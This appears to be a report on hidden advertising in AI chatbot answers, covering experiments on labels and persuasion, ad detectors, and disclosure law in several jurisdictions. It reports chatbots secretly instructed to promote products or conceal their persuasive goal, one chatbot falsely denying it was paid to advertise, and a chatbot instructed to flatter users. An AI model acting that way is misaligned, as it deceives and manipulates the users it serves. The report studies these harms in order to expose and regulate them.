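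The bank's name may also have made the chatbot's advice seem more expert, because a customer might expect a bank's AI to be well tested and to understand investment funds. If so, and if the bonus made the advice seem less impartial, the two effects could have cancelled out.

If disclosing a financial interest made an AI adviser less persuasive, that would not be enough to show that people had trusted it because they thought machines were neutral. People also discount advice from a human who turns out to be on commission. If disclosure weakened an AI adviser and a human adviser equally, it would show that motives matter, but not that a belief about machines had given the AI an advantage over the human. Testing for that advantage means comparing how much hiding a financial interest helps each of them.

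### Measuring amplification

Amplification is the extra persuasion that an AI gains over a person from keeping a financial interest hidden. It is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing (hiding the interest) depends on another (whether the adviser is an AI or a person):

Amplification = (AI, hidden − person, hidden) − (AI, disclosed − person, disclosed)

Each term is how many percentage points that adviser adds to the share of people who choose the sponsored product. The subtraction removes advantages that the AI has whether or not the interest is disclosed. If the AI writes clearer arguments or seems more competent, that should help it about equally in both cases.

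All the figures in this table are invented. They show how the same AI advantage with a hidden interest can have different causes.

| Invented case | AI, hidden | Person, hidden | AI, disclosed | Person, disclosed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People think the AI is neutral until they learn of the payment | 30 | 20 | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| The AI only argues better | 30 | 20 | 24 | 14 | 0 |
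| People still think the AI is neutral after disclosure | 30 | 20 | 29 | 12 | −7 |

In all three cases, the AI beats the person by 10 points when the interest is hidden. In the first, its lead shrinks to 2 points after disclosure, so amplification is 10 − 2 = 8 points. In the second, disclosure weakens both advisers by 6 points, so the lead stays the same. In the third, disclosure weakens the person much more than the AI, so amplification is negative even though belief in the machine's neutrality is strong. The formula therefore works only if the disclosure changes the belief.

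Greubel and colleagues' experiment supplies three of the four terms, taken from the differences in the last column of their results. The AI scored 52.8 with a hidden interest and 54.8 with a disclosed one, and the ordinary human advisers scored 31.3 with a disclosed one. The experiment had no human advisers with a hidden interest, but if they had scored 40, for example, amplification would have been (52.8 − 40) − (54.8 − 31.3) = −10.7. It would be positive only if revealing their bonus made human advisers more persuasive, which seems unlikely. Taken at face value, these results are evidence against amplification, but they would look the same if investors still believed the bank's chatbot was neutral after the disclosure.

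A decisive experiment would need to fill in all four terms and check the belief. It could run as follows:

1. Researchers recruit people who want a calorie app and, some days beforehand, measure how strongly they believe that machines are neutral. Asking just before the advice might put them on guard.
2. They randomly assign people to an adviser described as an AI or as a person, with the payment either hidden or disclosed. A further group gets no advice and provides the baseline.
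3. The same language model writes the advice in all four groups, with the same hidden instruction to promote one app. Goel and her colleagues used this approach, so it is practical.
4. The disclosure names the app and states that its maker is paying for the recommendation, in the same words for both kinds of adviser.
5. People choose an app and receive a paid subscription to it, so the choice has a consequence.
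6. Afterwards, they rate whether the adviser had a stake in their choice and, separately, how competent it seemed.

If a disclosure did not change people's choices, the ratings would show whether it had changed their belief that the AI was neutral. If people still thought the AI had no stake after reading that the app's maker was paying, the researchers would have to try a stronger disclosure. If their belief in its neutrality had weakened sharply, perceived neutrality would be a poor explanation for the AI's influence.

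The description of the human adviser would matter a great deal. People may already suspect that a shop assistant works on commission, so disclosure would tell them little, but they might assume that an independent dietitian has nothing to sell. An experiment could therefore find amplification when it compares an AI with the shop assistant and none when it compares the AI with the dietitian. Including both advisers would show whether people think machines are unusually neutral or just more neutral than salespeople.

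If about half the participants chose the promoted app, such an experiment would need roughly 1,200 people in each of its four main groups, or nearly 5,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting 8 points of amplification. That is about twice the number of investors in Greubel and colleagues' study. The app should also not be so popular that almost everyone would choose it anyway, because then even a very persuasive adviser could do little to increase its share.

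Live conversation would complicate the experiment further, because people who suspect a sales pitch may argue more, as they did with ChatGPT after the political warnings, and the model would then write different replies. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a fixed recommendation that people can't reply to. If amplification appeared only in the live version, perceived neutrality would probably be helping the AI by keeping people from challenging it.

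## Whether people notice the advertising and what a label does

When a diet plan recommends a calorie app, a sponsorship label protects the reader only if they see it, understand that it means someone paid, connect the payment with the adviser's reasons for recommending the app, and give the recommendation less weight. If any of these steps fails, the advice is about as persuasive as it would have been without a label.

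The losses compound because each step applies only to readers who got through the one before. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of readers see the label, 80% of those understand it, 50% of those connect it with the advice, and 70% of those discount the advice. About 17% of all readers would then discount the advice. If every reader saw the label, that share would rise only to 28%, because the later steps would still lose the same proportion of readers.

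### Native advertising in the news

Much of the early evidence on labels comes from native advertising in online news. *Going Native* (Wojdynski and Evans, 2016) tested how a label's wording and position affect readers. According to FIPP's *Consumers can't tell native ads from editorial content*, people in the first experiment read a native advertisement and an ordinary story. The advertisement had 12 versions, which differed in the label's wording and in whether the label appeared at the top, middle or bottom of the page.

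The researchers also tracked readers' eyes to measure directly whether they looked at the label. Netimperative reports that only 40% of readers looked at a label at the top of the page, where labels usually go, compared with 60% at the bottom and 90% in the middle. The label in the middle had an outlined box around it, which may partly explain its higher figure.

The wording made a large difference to the second step. Readers were seven times more likely to identify the article as paid content when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it said "brand voice" or "presented by". Most readers may still have missed it, since a rise from 2% to 14%, for example, would be sevenfold. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) cite several studies in which many people did not know that "sponsored" meant paid advertising. A reader might think that a company was supporting the website, much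 as a bank sponsors a football team.

Readers who recognised the advertisement generally thought less of it. In the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*, Wojdynski wondered whether recognition would change as the novelty wore off. Amazeen and Muddiman later found in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust* that readers had much the same difficulty recognising native advertising. They had more success with inoculation, teaching people about a persuasion tactic before they meet it.

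In 2020, Wojdynski and Evans developed the Covert Advertising Recognition and Effects (CARE) model. It describes what influences whether people recognise a hidden attempt to persuade them, and how recognition affects their response. The label is only one influence. *Native Advertising in a Mobile Era* uses the model to study readers' ability and motivation to process what they read, including whether the device matters. Someone skimming a diet plan on a phone while cooking probably has little ability or motivation to attend to a small grey label.

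Two reviews of the wider research reach similar conclusions about whether people notice disclosures and recognise persuasion, but differ on how this changes their response. Boerman and Van Reijmersdal's *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* reviewed 21 studies and found that few people notice disclosures, but those who do draw on what they know about how advertising persuades. Results were mixed on whether people then read more critically, liked the brand less or became less inclined to buy.

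*A meta-analysis of the effects of disclosing sponsored content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers based on 57 data sets. Disclosure increased recognition, persuasion knowledge and resistance. It also lowered the content's credibility and people's opinions of the brand and the source. Labels in older media therefore have an effect on average, but that average includes both readers who saw the label and readers who missed it, and a lower opinion of a brand does not necessarily change what people buy.

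People think less of a source when they notice its advertising, which gives publishers a reason to keep labels discreet. Amazeen and Muddiman found that native advertising worsened attitudes towards the publisher and made it seem less credible. The damage was greater for online publishers than for established newspapers, whose reputations may have protected them. A chatbot company that wants its answers to seem trustworthy has the same reason to choose a discreet label.

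### The Michigan chatbot with and without a label

*Ads That Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the Michigan experiment. The researchers told 179 people in the United States that the study was about a chatbot's personality. Participants spent about half an hour on everyday tasks, such as reviewing a film, planning a weekend away or drafting a cover letter, and then used the chatbot however they liked. They rated it before the researchers asked about advertising.

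The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. Each version ran on either GPT-3.5 or the more capable GPT-4o, which made six groups of about 30 people. The label was a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of any answer that contained an advertisement. Clicking it opened a window that named the advertised products and explained why the user was seeing them. The design imitated the labels on Google's search results and Bing Chat.

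Of the 58 people who had a labelled chatbot, 51.7% said they noticed the label and two clicked on it. Tang and Shin report that half of those shown labelled advertisements did not notice any advertising language. The true figure for the Michigan label may be lower than 51.7%, because the researchers asked people directly whether they had noticed any "sponsored" buttons, which can prompt false memories. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's political persuasion experiment, 29.5% of people whose chatbot had no AI label remembered seeing one. If people who missed the Michigan label had misremembered as often, only about three in ten would really have seen it. They probably did so less often, since an AI label is easier to imagine on a chatbot than a sponsorship label.

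Between 67% and 88% of people in each advertising group noticed that the chatbot mentioned products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. Some assumed that the chatbot had named Coursera or LinkedIn because they were popular and well regarded, rather than because companies had paid. One participant described the products as "trustable brands" that raised no concerns. Others mistook the advertisers' web links for references, which made the chatbot seem more credible.

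With GPT-4o, people rated the chatbot with advertising as more helpful and more credible than the one without, whether or not the advertising was labelled. Labelling the advertising lowered the chatbot's scores on all five measured qualities: credibility, helpfulness, convincingness, relevance and neutrality. The neutrality score is hard to interpret, however, because people's answers to its three questions were inconsistent (Cronbach's alpha = 0.42).

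The more capable model, GPT-4o, advertised more effectively. Participants viewed products from the unlabelled GPT-4o chatbot 19.1% more positively than products in any other group. They viewed products 16.7% more negatively with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4o, and one participant called GPT-3.5 "more of a salesperson". GPT-3.5 also had more trouble dropping an advertisement when a user objected. Clumsy advertising may therefore alert users that they are being sold something, and they may lose that warning as models improve. GPT-4o is already an old model by the standards of late 2026.

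With about 30 people in a group, some of these differences could easily be due to chance. The study also did not measure whether anyone bought or used an advertised product. Participants said the chatbot had influenced them, and one planned to try its meal plan, but people who used the chatbot without advertisements also planned to follow its suggestions. Half of the people shown advertisements noticed none, even though the chatbot advertised nearly eight times in an average conversation, probably far more often than a company would risk.

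When people did become suspicious, they talked to the chatbot instead of clicking on the label. About 18 asked it about the advertising or told it to stop, with messages such as "Remove the portion about Nike, please." One asked whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. The participant later complained that the chatbot had lied by telling a "technically true thing". Tang and colleagues conclude that advertising controls should be inside the conversation. That would suit how people behave, but the chatbot would have to answer questions about its own advertising reliably, which it did not do here.

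People who search with AI also have trouble noticing advertising. Zelch, Hagen and Potthast surveyed people about native advertising in generated search results and found that participants often missed brand or product placements they were not expecting. People may be starting to expect advertising now that ChatGPT carries it. But ChatGPT's users have learned to expect ads in a labelled box, which may not help them notice one written into an answer.

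### Where a labelled advertisement should go

The Michigan label was at the bottom of the answer, so even a reader who saw it had to work out which sentence it referred to. Ai and colleagues tested a more precise label, which enclosed the words of the advertisement. They turned readers' choices between positions into scores that add up to 1, so each of the four positions would score 0.25 if readers had no preference.

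Readers liked the unlabelled advertisement best when it came late in the answer (0.352) rather than at the end (0.281), but they preferred the labelled one at the end (0.364) to late in the answer (0.252). A label apparently makes readers see the advertisement as an interruption instead of part of the advice.

The position readers prefer for an advertisement is not always the best one for the advertiser. When the researchers asked which advertisement people would be more likely to click, the late position scored 0.199 without a label, compared with 0.325 for the end. Operators paid by the click therefore have less to gain from hiding an advertisement in the middle of the advice than readers' overall preferences suggest. With a label, the end of the answer did best on both overall preference and likelihood of clicking, so a company that labels its advertisements could put them last without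 getting fewer clicks than it would in another position. The study did not compare clicks with and without the label, and clicks are a poor measure of how well an advertisement works if it works by shaping advice.

### When people learn what the adviser is trying to do

A label may not work even when people see and understand it, because they may not connect it with the advice, as Salvi and colleagues suspect happened in their bookshop. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, with 1,500 people in the United Kingdom, isolates this problem unusually well. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label remembered it. They also understood it, since at least 98% of people in every group, including those without a label, knew that they had talked to an AI. The label still failed to reduce persuasion because it contained nothing about what the chatbot was trying to do, so people did not connect it with the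 advice.

For another group, the card with the AI label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other two. Compared with people who saw the AI label alone, people in this group were 0.71 points more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, argued back 0.49 points more and found the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative, all on seven-point scales.

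A similar card before a diet plan might quote the instruction to mention a calorie app "in a positive light". That would give the reader much more information than the word "Sponsored". The two cases differ, though, because people often have their own reasons for opposing a policy, which they can use to argue back, while few have a view about calorie apps. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested the card's contents together, so the order to conceal may have alarmed people more than the attempt to persuade. Users who saw such a card every day might stop reading it. The card also works only if it is true, so an operator that hides its motives from users would have to describe them accurately. The researchers therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

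Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. Advertisers could expect the same reaction, so few would adopt this kind of label voluntarily.

A separate warning may make an ordinary label more effective. *Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance* (2020) tested labels on promotional messages with and without an earlier notice meant to activate people's persuasion knowledge. The label alone did not always alert people. Both the forewarning and readers' existing media literacy strengthened the label's effect on distrust. But participants in the labelled bookshop also read a warning, and most still chose a sponsored book.

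People can also complete the first three steps and fail at the last. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which 2,800 people discussed a real dispute in their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat each user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw a blank banner above the chat. Other groups saw a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI, that it tended to flatter, or that it tended to flatter and that this could do social and personal harm.

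The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on how right they felt or whether they intended to repair the relationship. People apparently still enjoy praise when they know it is flattery. An app recommendation should be easier to discount, because the user is less personally invested in it.

Readers who suspect that advice is biased still have to decide how much less to believe it, and they need some other basis for choosing. A person who suspects that a chatbot is promoting one calorie app may not know the name of another. This could help explain why the investors in Greubel and colleagues' experiment followed a bank's chatbot as readily as a neutral one, even after learning of the bank's interest.

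### Software that looks for advertisements

Software might be able to detect advertisements that an operator does not label. Ordinary ad blockers recognise the addresses and page elements that deliver advertising, but an advertisement inside an AI answer is only text, so a detector has to recognise it from the wording.

Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained and tested several detectors on a set of 44,727 answers. Of these, 30,731 came from AI search services such as Copilot and Perplexity, and the other 13,996 were versions into which language models had inserted an advertisement. The detectors trained on 32,727 of the answers. The detectors fall into three types:

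- Sentence detectors judge whether one sentence naturally follows another, as it would in an answer without advertising.
- Word-level detectors read the whole answer and mark each word or word fragment as part of a product's name, the advertiser's name, the rest of the advertisement, or ordinary text.
- Lightweight detectors look at the words in a single sentence without its context. They need little computing power, so they could easily run on a phone.

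The researchers then imitated an advertiser trying to avoid detection. They kept the products and answers the same but had language models write the advertisements in new styles. An overt advertisement draws attention to the product, while a covert one mentions it subtly, perhaps as one option among several. Either can make a rational appeal, based on features and prices, or an emotional one. They also replaced the models that wrote the original advertisements with newer ones.

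The table shows the percentage of advertisements each detector found. The first column of figures is for the style the detectors were trained on, and the other two are for advertisements that newer models wrote in new styles.

| Detector | Familiar style | Overt and emotional | Covert and rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, word-level | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| BERT, word-level | 98.3% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
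| ModernBERT, sentence | 97.7% | 99.2% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, sentence | 93.8% | 93.2% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, lightweight | 91.4% | 71.1% | 43.0% |
| Support-vector machine, lightweight | 81.2% | 72.4% | 50.8% |

The best detector performed almost as well when the advertising style changed, but the lightweight detectors missed roughly half of the covert, rational advertisements, such as a passing suggestion to use a calorie app because it makes counting easier. Emotional advertisements were usually easier to detect, perhaps because an emotional story takes more words.

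A useful detector must also avoid flagging answers that contain no advertising. The test set had 4,316 such answers, and the precision figures imply that the best detector wrongly flagged about 10 of them, the random forest about 230 and the support-vector machine about 1,700. False alarms matter more when advertisements are rare. If 100 of every 10,000 answers contained a covert, rational advertisement, the best detector would find 99 of them and raise about 23 false alarms, so roughly four in five of its warnings would be right. The random forest would find 43 and raise about 530 false alarms, so users would soon learn to ignore it.

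Removing an advertisement is harder than detecting one, because the software has to find exactly where the advertisement starts and ends. The best detector correctly marked the exact boundaries of 82% of the separate parts of advertisements in the familiar style and 69% in the new covert, rational style. A blocker built on this detector would sometimes leave part of an advertisement behind or delete part of the advice.

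The results apply to advertisements that a model adds to a finished answer. Heineking and colleagues plan to test answers that a model writes under an advertiser's influence from the start, which may be much harder to detect. In the bookshop study, the chatbots sometimes favoured books by adding caveats about rival ones, which a detector trained to look for product promotion might miss. If a chatbot suggests an itinerary for Japan because a Japanese travel organisation paid for it, the whole itinerary is the advertisement, so there is no separate advertising sentence to detect.

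Detectors of this kind recognise what inserted promotion looks like, not whether anyone paid for it, so they could flag a chatbot's unpaid praise for an app and miss a paid recommendation written in plain language. Even a perfect detector would help with only the first of the four steps, since a user who sees the warning still has to understand it, connect it with the advice and discount the recommendation. Users also have to install the detector, and people who believe that machines are neutral have little reason to do so.

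### What a label implies about everything else

A label on one item may change how people read the others. If a chatbot marks one calorie-counting app as sponsored, a user may conclude that nobody paid for the rest of the answer. That conclusion is justified only if the operator labels all paid content.

Suppose a chatbot makes 100 recommendations, 30 of them paid for, and labels 20 of the paid ones. Of the 80 unlabelled recommendations, 10 (12.5%) are paid for. A user who knew these figures should trust an unlabelled recommendation more than if there were no labels, when the chance of payment would be 30%. But it would be a mistake to treat the chance as zero. An operator could take advantage of users who make this mistake by labelling its obvious advertisements and leaving its most profitable ones unmarked.

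Labels can miss commercial influence even when the operator is honest. The chatbot may have relied on a web page written by an app's maker, or a search tool may have returned an unlabelled advertisement. ChatGPT's labelled boxes mark the advertisements OpenAI sells, not marketing that reaches the answer by another route. A clearer separation between box and answer may also make the answer look more impartial.

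Several experiments with labels come close to testing whether a label on one item changes people's opinion of unlabelled items, without doing so. Ai and colleagues compared the same advertisement with and without a label, but did not test the label's effect on opinions of other items. In Salvi and colleagues' labelled bookshop, every sponsored book had a label, so there was no unlabelled sponsored book for people to trust too much. Tang and colleagues did not compare people's trust in the chatbot's labelled and unlabelled answers.

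The limited evidence suggests that labels can also have the opposite effect and reduce trust in the whole source. People in the Michigan study rated the labelled GPT-4o chatbot lower than the unlabelled one, and Eisend and colleagues found that disclosure lowers people's opinion of a source in general. A user who sees a label might therefore become more suspicious of the entire diet plan. But both findings concern the source of the labelled content, and a box below the answer may seem to come from an advertiser rather than ChatGPT.

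Researchers could test this directly by giving all participants the same diet plan, which would include an unlabelled paid suggestion for an app. Half would also see a labelled advertisement for an unrelated product below the plan. If this half chose the app more often than the other half, the label would have made the unlabelled suggestion look impartial. If they chose it less often, the label would have reminded them that the chatbot's owner sells advertising.

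## Labelling rules in force and proposed

Chatbot law contains separate duties to tell people that they are talking to an AI and to tell them that someone paid for a recommendation. Utah enacted both in a 2025 law on mental-health chatbots. Utah Code's *Disclosure requirements* (2026) requires the company that supplies such a chatbot to make it disclose that it is an AI and not a human. The neighbouring section, Utah Code's *Restrictions on advertising* (2026), bars the company from using the chatbot to advertise a specific product in a conversation unless the chatbot identifies it as an advertisement.

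An AI label can't replace a sponsorship label because it is the same on every message. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 recommendations and companies have paid for 10 of them. If all 100 carry an AI label, a user who reads it still has a 10% chance of getting a paid recommendation each time. The user would know which ones to doubt if those 10 also carried a sponsorship label.

An AI label might even work against the user by bringing the machine heuristic to mind and making the advice seem more impartial. However, experiments with AI labels have found little sign of this on average.

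### The FTC's general rule

The main federal rule in the United States is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices of every kind. Under a policy statement from 1983, the FTC considers a practice deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A company makes a claim, or leaves something out, in a way that is likely to mislead people.
2. The people it misleads are interpreting it reasonably in the circumstances.
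3. The point is likely to affect what they choose or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. It can act when a practice misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers, so users' belief that a chatbot is neutral has some legal relevance. If an operator argued that everybody knows chatbots carry advertising and so no reasonable user expects impartial advice, the FTC could respond with survey evidence that many people do expect it.

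The agency's 2015 statement on native advertising applies this test to format. If an advertisement looks like independent content, the company needs a disclosure near it that people will notice and understand. The accompanying guide extends responsibility beyond the advertiser to others who help create or present the material, such as advertising agencies and affiliate networks. An operator that writes a hidden instruction to praise an app has helped create the advertisement.

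FTC staff also wrote to search companies in 2002 and 2013 about separating paid results from unpaid ones. In the 2013 letters, staff asked for visual cues and text labels, and stated that the same principle would apply to future forms of search. A spoken answer, like a chatbot's prose, has no separate box for advertisements. For voice search, staff wanted a spoken disclosure that listeners could hear and understand.

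In *The Luring Test* (2023), the FTC attorney Michael Atleson warned that people may trust generative AI's answers too much because they seem impartial. He wanted AI output to distinguish paid material from unpaid, and wanted people to know when a commercial relationship was steering them towards a product. He listed knowing whether one is talking to a machine as a separate requirement.

The FTC reported that a programme of the nonprofit Aspen Institute had named the post to a hall of fame for writing about AI. But in March 2025, under new leadership, the agency removed four years of business guidance posts from its website, according to a Wired report cited by Common Dreams. Atleson's post dates from those four years. It was staff advice and never bound anyone, so Section 5 still applies, but companies lost unusually plain official guidance that it covers a recommendation inside a chatbot's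 answer.

### The FTC's proposal on hidden objectives

In 2026 the FTC returned to the subject of hidden aims in AI systems. Covington's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* reports that the agency took comments until 31 July on a statement about accuracy and the steering of outputs. Under the proposal, a company that deceives consumers about an AI system's objectives violates Section 5. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* says the FTC is targeting politically motivated steering, such as when a company secretly trains its model to give ideological answers.

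The reasoning applies at least as well to a paid recommendation. Someone who asks for a diet plan assumes that the system's objective is to produce a good one, when part of the objective is to sell an app. It is unclear whether the FTC would use the statement this way. In *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, Frankfurt Kurnit notes that two Republican commissioners passed the statement 2–0 on the instruction of an executive order, and expects commissioners whom the president can remove at will to follow the president's priorities.

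The law firm ZwillGen objects that developers do not start with a neutral model and then steer it. Engineers have to build accuracy and neutrality, so there is no untouched baseline against which to measure deception. This is a serious problem for political answers, where people disagree about what a neutral reply would be. It matters less for paid advice, because neither version of the system has to be neutral for an investigator to compare its answers with and without the payment, as in Qiu and Mei's formula.

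### American state laws

Utah's advertising rule covers only chatbots that hold therapist-like conversations, and only if the supplier presents them as able to provide therapy or a reasonable person would believe that they can. The Standard-Examiner's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* quotes the main condition, that the chatbot "clearly and conspicuously identifies the advertisement as an advertisement". The chatbot must also disclose any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement behind the promotion. Because the rule covers advertising "in a conversation", it plainly applies to a promotional sentence within an answer.

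Mondaq's *Utah Enacts AI Amendments Targeted at Mental Health Chatbots and Generative AI* reports that suppliers are liable for fines of up to $2,500 per violation, but have a defence if they adopt a detailed safety policy and file it with the state. The law also protects users who never notice a label, because it bars suppliers from using what a person types to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. If a user says they binge at night, for example, the supplier may not use that to sell them a calorie app. Suppliers may still use what a person types to decide whether to show an advertisement for the chatbot itself.

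A Utah mental-health chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before first use, when a user returns after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks, while the advertising notice must accompany the advertisement. Utah has reduced the AI notice further for other chatbots. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, a companion law requires it only when a consumer asks directly or the interaction is "high-risk", such as when a system collects sensitive information and helps with a significant financial, legal or medical decision.

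California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase. Although the law concerns purchases, an operator can comply by disclosing that the bot is a bot, without mentioning who profits. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots and the federal GUARD Act, a bill senators introduced in October 2025, also deal with whether people know they are talking to a machine.

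State rules face some political risk. BCLP notes that an executive order of 11 December 2025 is meant to restrain state regulation of AI, and Covington expects disputes over how state AI laws fit with federal consumer protection.

### European rules already on the books

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive contains three rules that bear on paid advice. A business misleads by omission if it fails to make its commercial intent clear, the context does not reveal it, and the average consumer is likely to make a different decision as a result. The other two rules are on a blacklist, so a regulator doesn't have to prove an effect on consumers. One bans paid promotion in editorial content in the media unless the business makes the payment clear. The other, which the EU added in 2019, bans providing search results without disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking.

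The blacklist does not clearly cover chatbots. A diet plan written for one person may not count as editorial content in the media. A list of five calorie apps looks more like search results, and the Directive defines ranking by the prominence a trader gives to products, regardless of the technology used. The rule on omission covers both cases, but a regulator relying on it must show a likely effect on consumers' decisions, for which the bookshop experiments would be useful evidence. These rules bind any trader and anyone acting on a trader's behalf, so both the app's maker and the operator could be liable.

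Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to make clear, for each advertisement, that it is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears, who paid if that was someone else, and the main reasons this user is seeing it. The word "Sponsored" alone is therefore not enough. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores what its users supply and distributes it to the public, which fits Instagram much better than a private conversation with a chatbot. The Act also counts a promotion as an advertisement only if it is paid for, so the rule does not cover an operator that recommends its own product.

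The EU's AI Act mostly requires labels that disclose the use of AI. Under Article 50, a chatbot's provider must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. ChatGPT's operator may therefore not have to give its users any notice. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that EU governments were still negotiating amendments in March 2026. The Commission's original proposal would have delayed a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, but not the notice for chatbots.

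Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Steering a user to a second-rate calorie app that costs a few euros a month would hardly qualify. Promoting a sponsored payday loan might, if the chatbot hid the cost from someone in financial trouble. The American law firm Goodwin (2025) concluded that the Act places only minimal obligations on most chatbots and customer-service assistants.

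### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. It would keep the existing rules on omissions and the blacklist. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal. The regulation would apply 12 months after entering into force. Goodwin had estimated that it could enter into force by late 2027, in which case companies would have to comply from late 2028.

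Article 26 of the proposal, which has nothing to do with Article 26 of the Digital Services Act, deals with software that can make contracts for a consumer. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, explains how it would work:

1. On first use, the consumer chooses whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a certain price), or none.
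2. The consumer can change this choice at any time.
3. If the agent's provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent must disclose this.
4. The agent must then get the consumer's confirmation for that contract, even if the consumer had chosen to confirm none.

The duty falls on the business that offers the agent, either a shop with its own assistant or an independent company whose agent buys from many merchants. The article probably doesn't cover an agent that only recommends things, because the definition requires software that can take actions with legal effects. A chatbot with a checkout is a harder case because it can make contracts, but a sentence in a diet plan may not amount to proposing one.

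Article 26 does not cover financial services, although other EU law governs financial advice. The omission is awkward because some of the clearest evidence of harm from biased AI advice comes from Greubel and colleagues' investment experiment. People already use AI for these decisions. In a 2026 survey of 836 British retail investors, cited by Greubel and colleagues, 54% had used AI to find investment information.

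The proposal treats human influencers more strictly. Anyone who uses their popularity with an audience to promote products for payment would have to label every such communication "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". *United bans AI agents from bookings as Brussels targets paid AI picks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that brands and agencies would also be liable. Fixed wording is sensible, since readers of online news recognised "advertising" far more often than "presented by". But the definition fits chatbots poorly because it depends on popularity with an audience. A fitness influencer paid to praise the calorie app would have to use one of the two prescribed terms, while the operator of a chatbot that wrote the same praise would probably have to follow only the general rules.

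Under the package, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for some infringements that are widespread across the EU. Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued in the consultation that existing law already addresses these harms. Their argument holds for hidden payment inside an answer, because the rule on omissions is broad enough to cover it. The stronger argument for change is that one regulator with direct powers can enforce the rules faster than 27 with different national laws. The advertising industry also questions how more consumer rules fit with the EU's promise to simplify regulation (Talavera de la Esperanza, 2025, *The Digital Fairness Act and the EU’s Simplification Paradox*).

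*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well when they use AI agents.

### The United Kingdom and China

British law resembles the EU's. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans paid promotion in editorial content unless the payment is clear, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The advertising industry's code also requires marketing to be readily identifiable. Neither rule mentions chatbots, so, as in the EU, it is unclear whether a private answer counts as editorial content.

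China's rules on internet advertising, in force since May 2023, come closer to describing what a chatbot does. If a business promotes a product by explaining a subject, sharing an experience or reviewing products, and includes a link to buy it, the publisher must prominently mark the material as an advertisement. A diet plan that explains calorie counting and links to an app fits this description. Separate Chinese rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, so a sponsored answer could need both labels.

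### One sentence of paid advice

Suppose a chatbot's diet plan includes the sentence "Keep a record of your meals with PlateTally, which makes counting easy." PlateTally is a fictional example. The user sees the same words whoever gains from them, but the law treats some cases differently. The table shows the likely result if the operator discloses nothing.

| Who gains | US: Section 5 | EU: unfair practices rules | EU: Digital Services Act, Article 26 |
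|---|---|---|---|
| The app's maker pays the operator for the mention | Covered | Covered | Covered only if the chatbot counts as an online platform |
| The operator earns a commission on each subscription | Covered | Covered | Doubtful for the same reason |
| The operator owns the app | Covered if users would take the advice for independent | Covered by the rule on omissions, though nobody paid | Not covered |
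| Nobody pays the operator, and the chatbot repeats the maker's own web page | Probably not covered unless the claim is false | Probably not covered unless the claim is misleading | Not covered |

The last row shows the largest gap. The maker praised its product openly on its own website, and the operator took no money, so neither has hidden a payment. The chatbot left out where the praise came from. A rule requiring chatbots to name the source of product claims would help, but it would be a citation rule rather than an advertising rule.

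In the first two rows, the operator could comply by placing a statement such as "PlateTally's maker pays us to recommend it" directly before or after the recommendation. A general notice in the terms of service would not be enough for the FTC, and a small "Sponsored" link at the foot of a long plan would be risky because many users would not connect it with the recommendation. If the user asked whether anyone had paid for the suggestion and the chatbot denied it, as the Michigan chatbot did, the operator would have made a false statement about something that matters to the user.

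Enforcing these rules is simpler in one respect than researching persuasion, because a regulator need not show that the payment changed the recommendation. Even if PlateTally was the best app and the chatbot would have named it anyway, the operator still had to disclose the payment. But the regulator does need to discover that there was a payment, and the wording of the recommendation doesn't reveal it.

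### Keeping sponsors away from the answer

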